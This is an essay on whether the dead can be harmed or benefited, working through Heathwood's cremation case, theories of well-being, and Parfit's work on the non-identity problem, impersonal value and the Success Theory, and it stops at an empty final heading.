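# Whether the dead can be harmed or benefited: Parfit on harm to persons, impersonal value and life after the person is gone

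## The question and the terms it needs

Posthumous harm is harm to a person that is due to an event after that person's death. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether it exists. Aristotle reported a popular belief that a dead man can have good and bad fortune through honour, dishonour and what happens to his children. A generation later, Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us, and his reasoning also applies to everything after death. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) suggests that the first extended discussion of the subject in Western philosophy may be a 1974 paper by Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law. Ten years later, the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) that on some theories of well-being, an event after a person's death can make it true that the person had a worse life.

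Heathwood's recurring example is a man called Zed, who wants to be cremated and says so. After he dies, the people in charge of his remains bury them instead, and he never finds out. Was the burial bad for Zed?

To ask whether the burial was bad for Zed is to ask how well his life went for him and whether the burial has any bearing on that. This question is easily confused with whether the burial was wrong or whether it made the world worse. Someone may think the burial wrong without thinking it bad for Zed, for example because his relatives broke a promise to him. Someone may also think it made the world slightly worse, because it is a pity when last wishes are not fulfilled, and still deny that it was worse for Zed or for anybody else.

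Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked in general terms, say that nothing after death can harm or benefit the person who died. Yet much ordinary conduct seems to assume the opposite, or at least to fit better with it. People hesitate to ignore a will, to publish what a dead writer wanted kept private, or to take organs from someone who had refused. If the only way to wrong people is to harm them, as some moral theories imply, these scruples make sense only if the dead can be harmed.

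### Death and what comes after it

An older and better-known question is whether death itself is bad for the person who dies. *Mortal Harm* (Luper 2007) uses its title phrase for any harm for which death is responsible. Suppose that Zed died at sixty and would otherwise have had ten more years, most of them good. The loss of those years may be a mortal harm. The burial may be a posthumous harm, and a complaint about it takes the death as given and concerns only what other people did afterwards.

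One can accept mortal harm and deny posthumous harm. A person who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can say that death was bad for Zed because it deprived him of ten pleasant years, and that the burial was not bad for him, since nothing anyone does with his remains could alter the pleasure and pain in his life. Heathwood calls this combination coherent, and so in effect does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002). Someone might also suffer posthumous harm without mortal harm. Death may benefit a man in constant pain, and his relatives may still disregard what he asked of them.

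Feinberg, following Barbara Levenbook, defined death as the first moment at which the person no longer exists. On that definition, death comes after the person has gone, so an argument that nothing can harm people once they have ceased to exist would rule out mortal harm as well as posthumous harm. If death is instead the losing of life, the two kinds of harm remain distinct.

All this assumes that Zed has no afterlife. If he had one, later events could harm him in the usual way, by distressing him, and there would be no special puzzle. Heathwood therefore assumes that there is no afterlife. He also makes the stronger assumption that a person stops existing at death, which the American philosopher Fred Feldman named the termination thesis. *Are there dead persons?*, a paper on personal identity, describes the thesis as widely accepted and argues against it. Feldman rejects it too, because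 he thinks people typically persist for a while as corpses. The puzzle would remain even if he were right, because some deaths leave no corpse, every corpse eventually decays, and an heir can break a promise to the dead at any later time.

### Bad in itself and bad by comparison

A headache is intrinsically bad for the person who has it, meaning that it is bad for them in itself. Other things are extrinsically bad for a person, meaning that they are bad because of what they lead to or prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seeing a stranger fall and break an arm, which is not bad for the onlooker in itself but may cause painful sadness.

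Epicurus apparently held that an event can be extrinsically bad for people only by causing them something intrinsically bad. In 1970 Thomas Nagel pointed out that this leaves out prevention. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents suffering, even if it never leads to pleasure. The same drug would be bad for someone if it made them sleep through a joyful occasion. If a painless death is bad for the person who dies, it must be because it prevents something good.

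If pleasures and pains are the only intrinsic goods and evils, Zed's burial doesn't fit either pattern very well, because it neither caused him pain nor deprived him of pleasure. If it was bad for him, something other than pain must be intrinsically bad for people, or something other than pleasure intrinsically good, and the burial must have affected how much of it his life contained.

The comparative account is the usual way to make "a difference" precise. Carlson (2018) gives a standard formulation, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been on balance better off had the event not occurred. The word "overall" is needed because an event can harm someone in one respect and still benefit them on the whole, as when a rescuer saves your life but breaks your leg.

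For the dead, it is natural to compare lifetime well-being, which is everything intrinsically good for a person over a whole life minus everything intrinsically bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a visit to the dentist. The drilling hurts, so the patient is worse off during that hour than he would have been at home. But the filling spares him months of toothache, so the visit raises his lifetime total and is good for him. Because the comparison is between whole lives, we can ask whether an event was bad for someone before deciding when it was bad for them.

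Suppose Zed dies at sixty, after a life containing a net 600 units of well-being. Had he lived, he would have had eight good years worth 10 units each and then two bad years worth minus 10 each, bringing his total to 660. His death was therefore bad for him by 60 units. If he would instead have had two good years and eight bad ones, his total would have fallen to 540, and his death was good for him by 60 units. So on the comparative account, not every death is bad for the person who dies.

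For the burial, we instead compare two lives in which Zed dies at sixty. In one he is then buried, and in the other his relatives do as he asked. Both lives lack the ten lost years, so those years make no difference to the comparison. We cannot use the comparative account to tell whether the two totals differ without some view of what goes into a total.

The comparative account has its own problems. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg imagine the Joker spraying tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, when otherwise he would have sprayed it into both. He could also have left Batman alone. Surely he harms Batman, but the comparative account implies that he does not, since Batman would otherwise have been even worse off. The same problem arises for the dead. If Zed's relatives would otherwise have thrown his remains into the sea, and he would have hated that even more, then on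 this account the burial was not bad for him, whether or not wishes about remains matter.

The account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. In another of Johansson and Risberg's cases, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, but would otherwise have given him an even better set. The account implies that this harms Robin. Johansson and Risberg propose instead that an event harms people when it adversely affects their well-being, and they do not analyse "adversely affects" further.

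Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, makes a more sweeping objection. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of his paper, the dominant accounts of harm depend on what would otherwise have happened, and they go wrong in most standard cases. Wingårdh argues that in most such cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

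These are real difficulties for a theory of harm, but they are not specific to the dead, since the Joker's victim is alive. In Zed's case, we can stipulate that the relatives would otherwise have cremated him, and people will still disagree about whether the burial was bad for him. They disagree about well-being, and a better analysis of harm would not resolve that.

### Three kinds of theory of well-being

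Parfit sorted theories of what is good or bad for a person into three kinds, a classification most philosophers still use. On hedonistic theories, what is best for people is what makes their lives happiest, and only experiences such as pleasure and pain are good or bad for them in themselves. On desire-fulfilment theories, what is best for people is what best fulfils their desires throughout their lives. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones.

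Hedonism seems to exclude posthumous harm. Zed's experiences are complete when he dies, and his total is 600 whether his relatives bury him or cremate him. Some impure versions of hedonism allow for such harm. In Feldman's version, only pleasures are good for us, but a pleasure's value depends partly on whether what the person takes pleasure in is true. If Zed had enjoyed the thought that his ashes would be scattered at sea, the value of that enjoyment would depend on what his relatives did. But this version makes a life's value depend on more than how it feels from the inside, and many people drawn to hedonism will reject it.

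Desire-fulfilment theories imply the opposite. In the sense these theories require, a desire is fulfilled if what the person wants happens, whether or not the person notices. Zed wanted to be cremated, but his relatives buried him. Suppose that fulfilling this desire is worth 5 units, frustrating it is worth minus 5, and everything else in his life is worth 600. His total is then 605 if his relatives cremate him and 595 if they bury him, so the burial was bad for him by 10 units. That is a small loss compared with the 60 units he lost by dying, though the proportion depends only on the figures chosen.

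The theory implies this in its simplest form, which counts every desire. Hardly anyone defends that form, and Parfit did not. The version he called the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life, but he argued that even on this version, some events after a person's death can affect how well their life went.

On objective list theories, the answer depends on the list. Parfit's sample of bad things includes being betrayed, slandered, deceived and deprived of dignity, and people can slander the dead. His sample of good things includes knowledge, which Heathwood uses to construct a case. The actor Christopher Walken expects the director Quentin Tarantino to win at the next Oscars but dies before the ceremony, and Tarantino does not win. If false belief is bad for people in the way that knowledge is good for them, Walken's life contained one more bad thing than if Tarantino had won.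 Some readers will take this as a reason to keep false belief off the list. It is not obvious that anything on Parfit's list covers Zed's unwanted but respectful burial, unless it counts as a loss of dignity.

A desire theorist and a list theorist may agree that an event was bad for someone but disagree about why. Parfit's example is deception. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for people because they do not want to be deceived, while a list theorist thinks people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them. After a death, the two may also disagree about whether an event was bad for the person at all. If Zed never cared what anyone would say about him, slander after his death frustrates none of his desires, but it could still be bad for him on an objective list theory.

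Philosophers have not agreed on which kind of theory is true, so we cannot settle Zed's case by applying an agreed theory. Some of them reason in the opposite direction, from a view about posthumous harm to a theory. Ben Bramble, for example, has defended hedonism on the ground that it rules out posthumous harm. Anyone who finds it absurd that a burial could be bad for a dead man has some reason to be wary of theories that imply it. Someone who thinks that Zed has lost something likewise has some reason to be wary of hedonism.

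### "Harm" and "bad for"

So far this report has used "harms Zed" and "is bad for Zed" interchangeably. Feldman, who accepts the comparative account of what is bad for a person, warned in 1991 that the two may differ in meaning. He suspected that the concept of harm might include an extra condition, under which nobody can be harmed by what happens when he no longer exists, though it might still be bad for him.

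One way to arrive at that condition is to suppose, as Walter Glannon does, that harm leaves people worse off than they were before. If the dead have no level of well-being, not even zero, they cannot be worse off than they were, and posthumous harm is impossible more or less by definition. But the before-and-after idea gives the wrong result even for some living people. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is on his way to full recovery from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up no worse off than he was while ill, but she has still harmed him, because he would have been well without the drug.

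Even if Feldman's suspicion is right and "harm" is the wrong word for what the burial did to Zed, the more important question is still open, namely whether his life went worse for him because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "posthumous harm" for anything after a person's death that is bad for that person, so rejecting the word "harm" would not settle whether Zed suffered posthumous harm in this broad sense.

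Presumably, the dead can be benefited if and only if they can be harmed. Heathwood treats posthumous harm and benefit together, and Johansson and Risberg note wide, though not universal, agreement that harm and benefit call for parallel accounts. If the burial was bad for Zed because it frustrated his wish, then cremation would have been good for him because it would have fulfilled it. This affects what people can owe to the dead. In a 2019 paper on compensation, Todd Karhu took it as obvious that nobody can compensate a victim who has been killed. But if events after death can be good for the person who died, then finishing the victim's work or clearing their name might be compensation, however inadequate.

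## Parfit on harm to persons and impersonal value

Someone might hold that burying Zed made the world slightly worse, though not worse for Zed or anyone else. This assumes that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, which many people doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit's wording of the contrary idea, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If this idea is right, anyone who objects to the results of the burial has to name a victim, and Zed is the obvious candidate. Parfit came to reject the idea. His arguments concerned people who do not exist yet, and between 1976 and his death in 2017 he changed his mind about what should replace the idea.

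### Two forms of principle

The contrast began as a dispute among utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being. According to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), the philosopher Jan Narveson was the first to commit himself explicitly to a "person-affecting" utilitarianism rather than an "impersonal" one. An impersonal principle might require us to increase happiness, whereas Narveson's required us to affect people for the better. He denied that bringing people into existence does this, so he favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people. His view avoided two implications of the impersonal version: that enlarging a population could be an improvement even if everyone ended up worse off, and that couples normally act wrongly by staying childless.

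In *Rights, interests, and possible people*, Parfit (1976) distinguished future people, who will exist whichever way we act, from possible people, who will exist only if we act in one way. A person-affecting principle can deal with future people. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit later described a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. The tank leaks after two centuries, and radiation kills and injures thousands. If the same people would have existed anyway, the technician's laziness was bad for them, although none of them existed at the time.

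Possible people are a harder case for person-affecting principles. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live for only a few years, never develop, and often be in pain. Conceiving the child seems wrong, but under a person-affecting principle it can be wrong on the child's account only if conceiving people can affect them for the worse. Davies (1984), in *The Conception of Possible People*, took Parfit's 1976 paper to offer a choice between accepting that claim and adopting the impersonal principle.

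One of Parfit's reasons for accepting the claim concerned death. If we cannot benefit people by conceiving them, because there is no alternative state of theirs to compare, then it seems that we cannot benefit them by saving their lives either. In a companion paper, *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit warned that without such comparisons a person-affecting principle seems "doubtfully able to handle death". Davies accepted that result. He thought that rebuking a killer for having greatly harmed your friend misses the point, since your friend is no longer there to compare. But we can avoid this difficulty by comparing whole lives, the friend's actual life and the longer one he would have had. This doesn't require him to be in any condition after his death. We cannot make the same comparison for conception, because a person who was never conceived would have had no life to compare with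 the actual one.

### The two medical programmes

The missing second life gives rise to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), begins with how easily any of us might never have existed. If your parents had not conceived you within about a month of the time they did, you would never have existed. Any child they had later would have been as different from you as an ordinary brother or sister. Large social policies affect when people meet and have children. Parfit reckoned that after three centuries, nobody alive in a community would have existed under a different policy.

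In section 125 of the book, he imagined two rare conditions, J and K, which only special tests can detect. If a pregnant woman has J, her child will have a disability unless she takes a simple treatment. If a woman has K when she conceives, her child will have the same disability. There is no treatment for K, but it always disappears within two months. The disability isn't trivial, but the lives of people who have it are worth living.

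Health planners have money for only one of two programmes. Pregnancy Testing would test millions of pregnant women and treat those with condition J. Preconception Testing would test millions of women who intend to become pregnant and advise those with condition K to wait two months. At present 2,000 children a year are born with the disability, and either programme would reduce the number to 1,000. The effects on parents and everyone else would be equivalent.

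If the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children each year will have a disability that treatment would have prevented, and the decision is worse for all of them. If the planners cancel Preconception Testing instead, just as many children will have the disability, but had the programme gone ahead, their mothers would have waited and had other children. These children would then never have existed, and since their lives are worth living, the decision is not worse for them.

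Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. He stipulated that none of the children would ever learn that treatment had been possible, and then asked whether their disability was any worse because it could have been treated. He argued that it would be worse only if these children were worse off than the children who could not have been cured, and they are not.

The view that what is bad must be bad for someone implies that cancelling Preconception Testing has no bad effect on children. A planner who held this view should fund Pregnancy Testing even if Preconception Testing would prevent far more cases of disability. Parfit thought Preconception Testing would be the better programme if it achieved results in even a few more cases. An appeal to harm cannot explain why, because the children born without the disability would not be the same children who would otherwise have been born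 with it.

Parfit offered a case with more dramatic effects for anyone still unmoved. A community buries nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for several centuries, and enjoys a slightly higher standard of living as a result. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Their deaths are like those the lazy technician caused, but these people owe their existence to the energy policy, and forty good years are not worse for them than no life at all. Parfit still thought the catastrophe was clearly a bad effect of the policy.

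Parfit's Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, applies to choices in which the same number of people would exist either way. It holds that it is bad if the people who live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived, whether or not they are the same people. The rival person-affecting view, which he labelled V, holds that it is bad if people are affected for the worse. Q and V agree when the same people exist in both outcomes, but they differ over Preconception Testing, where the cancellation is in some way bad according to Q but not according to V.

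Parfit drew a more ambitious conclusion from his verdict on the programmes. If it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people, then its being worse for them cannot be the basic explanation of why it is bad. He expected the correct theory of beneficence, which he called Theory X and never claimed to have found, to count effects that are bad for people as bad, but for some other reason. This does not follow from the verdict alone, because two objections can be equally strong and have different grounds. The untreated children might have a personal complaint, the other outcome might be impersonally bad, and the two considerations might happen to balance. Some philosophers reject the verdict itself and think harm to particular people matters more.

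Parfit limited his conclusion to beneficence, our general reason to benefit people and protect them from harm. He did not apply it to our special obligations to people we have made promises to or owe gratitude to. So even if beneficence is fundamentally impersonal, we may still owe it to Zed to keep a promise we made him about his remains.

### Narrow and wide principles

We can reject the slogan that what is bad must be bad for someone and still give person-affecting explanations. In section 134 Parfit stated what he called the Person-affecting Restriction, which requires us to explain the morality of well-being entirely by what would be good or bad for the people our acts affect. Someone who thinks that a good life benefits the person who comes to have it can meet this requirement and still condemn choices that are worse for nobody.

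The narrow principle is one of at least two ways to compare outcomes. It holds that an outcome is worse for people if it would be worse for, or bad for, those who exist in it. This gives no reason to condemn the cancellation of Preconception Testing. The principle can also yield contradictions. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a wretched life and Jill never exists, and in another Jill has the wretched life and Jack never exists. The first outcome is bad for Jack, so the principle ranks it below the second. But the second is bad for Jill, so the principle also ranks it below the first.

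The wide principles compare how good each outcome would be for the people who exist in it. If the planners cancel Preconception Testing, the children who are born benefit from existing, but less than the children who would otherwise have been born. This objection to cancelling the testing refers only to what is good for people.

When the numbers differ, we must decide whether to compare total benefits or average benefits. If one population is twice as large as another and its members' lives are a little more than half as good, the larger population receives the greater total benefit. If we repeat this step, we eventually reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and the wide total principle ranks this above a smaller population with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 1984 he rejected the wide total principle because of it.

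Both wide principles assume that causing people to exist can benefit them. Parfit defended this assumption in Appendix G against two objections. The first relies on the Two-State Requirement, under which we benefit people only if we make them better off than they would otherwise have been at that time. If being dead is not a state in which anyone can be worse off, this requirement implies that rescuing people from drowning does not benefit them, so it needs at least one exception. The second objection relies on the Full Comparative Requirement, which is that we benefit people only by doing what will be better for them. Rescuing people can meet this requirement, because dying can be worse for someone, but causing them to exist cannot, because never existing would not have been worse for anyone.

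Parfit replied that if we can make an exception for saving a life, we can make one for giving life. If someone benefited me by saving my life just after it started, I need not deny that I also benefited from its starting. He proposed that starting to exist can be good for a person without being better for that person than the alternative. He claimed only that this belief is defensible, which seems about right. Someone could still accept the exception for saving a life, where a longer life can be compared with a shorter one, but reject it for giving life, where no such comparison is possible.

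### How impersonal our reasons should be

Near the end of the book, in section 150, Parfit wrote that "our reasons for acting should become more impersonal". He meant that we should sometimes stop giving priority to our own children, because if everyone gives it, all our children may be worse off. He also meant that we should not treat our own lives going well as our supreme aim, and that we should recognise that persons are less fundamental than we suppose, since we could describe a life fully without claiming that the person exists. He thought his conclusions were impersonal "in the clearest and strongest sense" only in the part on future generations, because there he thought we need principles about the lives people live that are not about what is good or bad for the people our acts affect.

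In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Robert Adams (1989) disagreed strongly with the case for greater impersonality. He examined Parfit's example of poor fishermen on an overfished sea. Each can feed his children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but if none limits his catch, all the children will be much worse off. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality, which tells each man to put his own children first, fails in its own terms. Following Arthur Kuflik, Adams answered that common-sense morality already tells the fishermen to restrict their catches together and condemns as unfair anyone who fishes freely while the others hold back, and Parfit granted the point.

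Adams also noticed that common-sense morality requires more than promoting people's interests. A lawyer ought to serve a client's interests largely because the lawyer ought to keep faith with the client, and deceiving the client for his own good would break that faith. This seems to me an important correction to any view that derives all our reasons concerning other people from how well their lives go. But neither point affects the medical programmes, where no one is favouring his own children or breaking faith with anyone. Adams separately objected that some of Parfit's paradoxes about future generations have solutions Parfit did not consider.

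Parfit eventually moved part of the way back to a person-affecting view. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a draft he submitted the day before he died, calls his earlier appeal to impersonal principles "a bad mistake". He had not changed his mind about the cases. Suppose that if Clare conceives a child now, the child will die at forty, and if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Parfit still thought she ought to wait, though conceiving now would be worse for no one. He now explained this by a wide person-affecting principle, because Clare would benefit her child much less by conceiving now than she could benefit the other child by waiting.

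To defend this explanation, Parfit had to deal with the Repugnant Conclusion, which had put him off the wide total principle. In his 2017 paper, he did so by counting both how much an outcome benefits people together and how much it benefits each of them. Compare a million people at a well-being level of 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total well-being, but each member of the smaller one receives a thousand times as much, and Parfit thought it plausible that the difference to each person mattered more. He conceded that other arguments might still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, and that fewer people shared his view of the original cases than he had once expected. Many thought that a bad effect matters less if it is worse for no one.

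By 2017, then, a reason could be person-affecting for Parfit without depending on harm. Clare's reason to wait is about benefits to people, but she would harm nobody by not waiting. "Person-affecting" and "impersonal" are Parfit's terms, while "harm-based reasons" is Heathwood's term for reasons against treating dead people in certain ways because doing so would harm them. A harm-based reason requires a particular person for whom the act is bad, which is a stricter condition than Parfit's wide principle imposes.

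### Sorting the reasons in the Venice case

All of these problems arise because some people would exist in one outcome and not in the other. But once a woman has died, nobody can affect whether she existed or who she was. The distinction is therefore simpler to apply to her than to future people, though applying it to her goes beyond Parfit's arguments about them.

Parfit imagined spending fifty years trying to save Venice, only for a flood to destroy it after his death. The Success Theory implies that this would be worse for him. He called that conclusion defensible, but said the same of its denial. A campaigner in his position would exist in both outcomes, so we can compare her life if Venice outlasts her with her life if it does not. If the second is less good for her, the flood is worse for her in the ordinary sense. Q, V and the narrow and wide principles will then all count the flood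 as a bad effect, other things being equal.

So the non-identity problem gives us no reason to accept or deny posthumous harm. Although there is a definite person to compare, the two versions of her life may not differ in value. Saving Venice after the campaigner's death cannot make her better off at that time than she would otherwise have been, so it fails the Two-State Requirement in Appendix G, as saving a life does on the strict reading. It could still meet the Full Comparative Requirement, if Venice's survival is better for her. Posthumous benefit therefore needs one fewer exception to these requirements than the benefit of coming to exist. But saving someone's life gives her more life, and saving Venice gives the campaigner nothing of that kind. If Venice's survival is better for her, it must be because it affects the value of the fifty years she has already had.

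Suppose an engineer could save Venice by closing a flood barrier. If he did nothing, people now alive would lose their homes or their lives, so he clearly has harm-based reasons to close it. He may have another harm-based reason that concerns the campaigner. Venice is also beautiful and irreplaceable, so its loss may be bad whether or not it is bad for anyone, which would give him an impersonal reason.

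In the first few decades, the flood may harm some future people by depriving them of Venice. But losing the city would also change where its inhabitants went, whom they married and when they had children, and these effects would spread. In three hundred years there may be nobody who would also have existed had Venice survived. If the people living then have poorer lives for the lack of Venice, this counts against letting the city flood under Q and the wide principles, even though the flood does not harm them.

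We can separate these reasons by varying the case. If Venice were a drab new suburb that nobody had devoted a life to, only the harm to the living would remain. The engineer would still have a very strong reason to close the barrier.

It is harder to construct a case that involves only the loss of something valuable. Even if Venice were empty of people, the campaigner, and perhaps the city's builders, would be among the dead who cared what became of it. A better example is a magnificent cavern that no one has ever found or will ever find. If it would be bad for a rockfall to destroy it, the badness is impersonal. I doubt that Parfit's cases do much to show that this would be bad. The medical programmes and the buried waste are about how well people's lives go, so someone could accept Q and still think that an unseen cavern is worth nothing. "Impersonal" covers both the claim that a lower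 quality of life is bad even when it is worse for nobody and the claim that some things have value apart from anybody's life, and the second claim needs its own defence.

To consider the campaigner alone, suppose that two abandoned towns are equally old and equally beautiful, and that nobody will visit either again. The barrier can protect only one. She spent fifty years trying to save one of them, and nobody ever took any trouble over the other. If the engineer has a reason to protect the town she worked for, it cannot come from the interests of the living or from a difference in the towns' value. Many people would feel that he has such a reason, but it might be gratitude or respect for what she did, and neither requires that losing the town would be bad for her. The 2017 paper allows that we can wrong people by acts that are not worse for them, and counts some cases of wronging the dead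 among the clearest examples.

Parfit's original example, a flood, is useful here because if no one could have prevented it, no one wronged the campaigner, broke a promise to her or showed her disrespect. Anyone who still thinks the flood was bad for her must think it made her life go worse.

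## Parfit's argument that events after death can make a life worse

Anyone who thinks the flood made the campaigner's life go worse must think that a life can go worse without the person ever noticing. Parfit (1984) defended a conditional version of this view in *Reasons and Persons*. In Appendix I, which covers theories of well-being, he argued that people who accept the Success Theory cannot consistently ignore what happens after death. In section 59, the source of the Venice case, he asked whether we should accept what that theory implies, and left the question open. He reworded both passages between the first printing in 1984 and the 1987 reprint, and some of the changes are relevant to the argument.

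### The sick stranger and the Success Theory

The simplest desire-fulfilment theory counts every desire a person has. Parfit called it the Unrestricted Theory and rejected it because of one case. In it, he meets a stranger whose disease people believe is fatal, and he comes to strongly want the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, which in the first printing happens "Much later, when I have forgotten our meeting". The Unrestricted Theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible.

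Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, calls this the problem of remote desires and thinks it still has no generally accepted solution. He also quotes James Griffin's complaint that our desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of them have no bearing on our own well-being. Parfit had seen the book in which Griffin wrote this in manuscript.

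For the 1987 reprint, Parfit removed the detail that he forgets the stranger and wrote instead, "We never meet again. Later, unknown to me". His notes to the reprints don't list this among his substantive corrections, but it improves the case. If he has forgotten the stranger, he has presumably stopped wanting the stranger to recover, and a reader might think that is why the recovery doesn't benefit him. That would have been awkward for Parfit, because the dead have stopped wanting things too. In the later wording, he may still be hoping for the recovery when it happens, and the recovery still doesn't seem to make his life go better.

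His remedy was to count only desires about one's own life. He compared this view, the Success Theory, with preference-hedonism, the version of hedonism he preferred, which holds that experiences are good or bad for people depending on whether they want them at the time. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be confused and euphoric, and a preference-hedonist can say that his life went better for it. But preference-hedonists count only features of life that a person can detect by introspection. Suppose a scientist's strongest desire is to solve some problem, and she wrongly believes for the rest of her life that she has solved it. Her false belief feels just like knowledge, so according to preference-hedonism the error is not bad for her. According to the Success Theory, it is worse for her that she did not solve the problem.

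It is not obvious which desires are about one's own life. If someone wants a life in which all his desires are fulfilled, the stranger's recovery would seem to count after all. Parfit replied that if he cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, a change only in what we can truly say about a thing. Similarly, wanting to live in a world where the stranger recovers is only nominally a desire about one's own life.

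But the comparison can't be a strict test. The misfortunes of a dead man's children don't really change him any more than the shaving cut changes Confucius, and the same is true of a living man whose children are far away. If only real changes could make a life worse, the Success Theory would exclude the cases Parfit wanted it to include. He needed a looser idea of what a person's own life involves, and he admitted that it is not always clear which desires the theory counts. He did not think this was an objection, and asked why it should always be clear what would be best for someone.

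Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and this desire is an important part of who they are. A win seems good for such a fan. A hedonist can count the fan's pleasure as a benefit, but under the Success Theory the fulfilled desire does not count as one.

### The exile and the dead parent

Parfit next imagined being an exile who cannot communicate with his children. He wants their lives to go well, and he might describe this as wanting to live the life of someone whose children do well. Unknown to him, an avalanche kills one of them. A Success Theorist should say that the exile's desire was not really about his own life, so the child's death is not bad for him. Many parents would find this hard to accept, and it is perhaps the clearest sign that the theory's restriction to desires about one's own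 life is too narrow.

In a second version, the exile had tried to give his children a good start, with the right education, good habits and psychological strength. One child is now unemployable because of the education his father gave him, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. These failures are partly the result of the exile's mistakes as a parent. He strongly wanted to be a successful parent, which is a desire about his own life. So according to the Success Theory, the children's failures are bad for him, even though he will never learn of them. The avalanche was a far worse thing to happen to a child than becoming a petty thief, but the exile had no part in it.

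Parfit then changed only the timing. The children's lives go badly because of the same mistakes, but only after the parent has died. He thought a Success Theorist should again say that the parent had a worse life. Some Success Theorists disagree, because they ignore the desires of the dead. Parfit's argument against them can be set out in five steps:

1. If the exile's children fail because of his mistakes, this is bad for him even though he never knows about it.
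2. So never knowing about a failure does not stop it from being bad for the person who failed.
3. The parent wants it to be true, even after his death, that he was a successful parent. It is irrelevant to this desire whether the children fail before or after he dies.
4. All that his death adds is that he will never know.
5. So his death makes no difference, and the children's failure after it is also bad for him.

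A hedonist will reject the first premise, which comes from the Success Theory. The third premise depends on what the particular parent wants. Parfit said he would answer yes if asked whether he wanted to have been a successful parent even after he was dead. Presumably most parents would too, but the argument would not apply to a parent who cared only about how his children did in his lifetime.

In both printings Parfit concluded that if it is irrelevant that a person never knows of an event, "we cannot defensibly claim that my death makes a difference". In the first printing he also wrote of the version of the Success Theory that excludes events after death, "I believe this theory to be indefensible". He cut that sentence from the reprint but kept the conclusion, so the change is mostly one of tone.

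The reprint also refers to the parent's failed attempts, where the first printing referred to his unfulfilled desire, and this revision may matter more. The new wording fits the cases better, since the second exile tried to do something and failed, whereas the first only hoped there would be no avalanche. It also brings Parfit close to an alternative that Heathwood describes, on which it is bad for people when their aims are frustrated, whatever we say about their other desires. Zed made cremation one of his aims simply by telling people he wanted it.

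### Fifty years for Venice

Section 59 is mainly about whether living people have reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Parfit discussed the dead because their wishes are the clearest examples of unconditional desires, which are desires for something to happen even if the desire itself has ended by then. If someone expects death to be the end of him but wants Venice to survive him, his desire cannot be conditional on his still having it at the time. Parfit then set the dead aside as irrelevant to his question about the living. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that what Parfit went on to say about the lost desires of the living does not commit him to indifference about events after death.

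One of Parfit's strongest desires was that Venice never be destroyed. If a flood destroyed it after his death, the Success Theory would not imply that he had a worse life, because the desire is about Venice rather than his own life. It would imply this if he had spent fifty years trying to save the city, because his life's work would then have been in vain, and his life would have been a failure in one of the ways that concerned him most.

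This pair of cases resembles the two exiles, but the failed parent was partly to blame for how his children turned out, whereas the campaigner need not have made any mistakes. If the flood makes her life worse, then bad luck after death is enough to make a life worse. Parfit also did not say how soon the flood comes. It would be natural to say that she had worked in vain if Venice was flooded a month after her funeral, but odd if it stood for another thousand years first, although her wish that it never be destroyed would be just as unfulfilled. It therefore matters whether she aimed to save Venice for good or only from the dangers of her own time.

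Parfit considered the claim that, once Venice is destroyed, we should say his life went less well than we had previously believed. In both printings he wrote that this claim "seems defensible, but so does its denial". This is consistent with Appendix I, where he said that Success Theorists cannot defensibly treat death as making a difference, because the argument there assumes the Success Theory and the verdict on Venice does not. One can defend the view that the destruction made no difference to how well his life went by rejecting the Success Theory. Parfit's argument rules out only the combined view that hidden failures are bad for the living because they frustrate desires of the relevant kind, but similar failures are never bad for the dead.

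Parfit thought that anyone who denied the claim about Venice seemed to be appealing to hedonism, because it was otherwise hard to see why a wasted life's work could not be bad for someone who never learned of the waste. But Mark Overvold, a desire theorist, had already denied posthumous harm on other grounds. He found it hard to see how anything that happens after people have ceased to exist could contribute to their self-interest. As Heathwood explains, Overvold's 1980 theory counts only desires for states of affairs that cannot obtain at a time when the person does not exist. Venice can survive without the campaigner, so her desire that it survive does not count.

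Overvold's restriction seems to exclude some desires of the living as well. Suppose the exile wants his children to flourish because of the way he brought them up. They could flourish in this way when he no longer exists, so Overvold would apparently have to say that their failure is not bad for him even while he is alive. This position is consistent, and Parfit's argument does not refute it, because anyone who holds it rejects the first premise. But it gives up part of what made the Success Theory attractive to non-hedonists.

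### What the other theories imply

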